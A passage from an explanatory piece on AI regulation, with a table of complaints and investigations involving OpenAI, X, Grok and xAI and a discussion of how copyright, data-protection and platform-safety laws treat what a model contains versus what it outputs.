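| noyb's complaints about OpenAI | Filed in April 2024 and March 2025 | Output, and whether false data remains in the model |
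| Ofcom and X | Deciding whether X met its duties, October 2026 | Illegal content on X and the handling of complaints |
| European Commission and X | Undecided on December 3, 2026 | X's assessment and reduction of risks, including those from Grok |
| California and xAI | Investigation and demand letter, January 2026 | The creation and distribution of illegal images |
| EU nudification ban | In application since December 2, 2026 | What the system can do and whether its safeguards work |

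Copyright and data protection laws apply most directly to what a model contains because they can treat stored information as a harm in itself. If a court finds that the weights contain an unlawful copy of a song, the copy is unlawful even if nobody can currently extract it. But if a judge orders the company to remove it, developers may not yet be able to do so reliably without training a new model.

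Ofcom and the Commission, in its investigation under the Digital Services Act, are concerned with people who encounter harmful material, so they have less reason to examine how a company stops it. If X kept every illegal image from appearing, Ofcom would have little reason to ask whether xAI had retrained Grok. But a regulator watching a public platform can miss what the same model produces in a private app, as the contrast between the @Grok account and the private chatbot showed in January.
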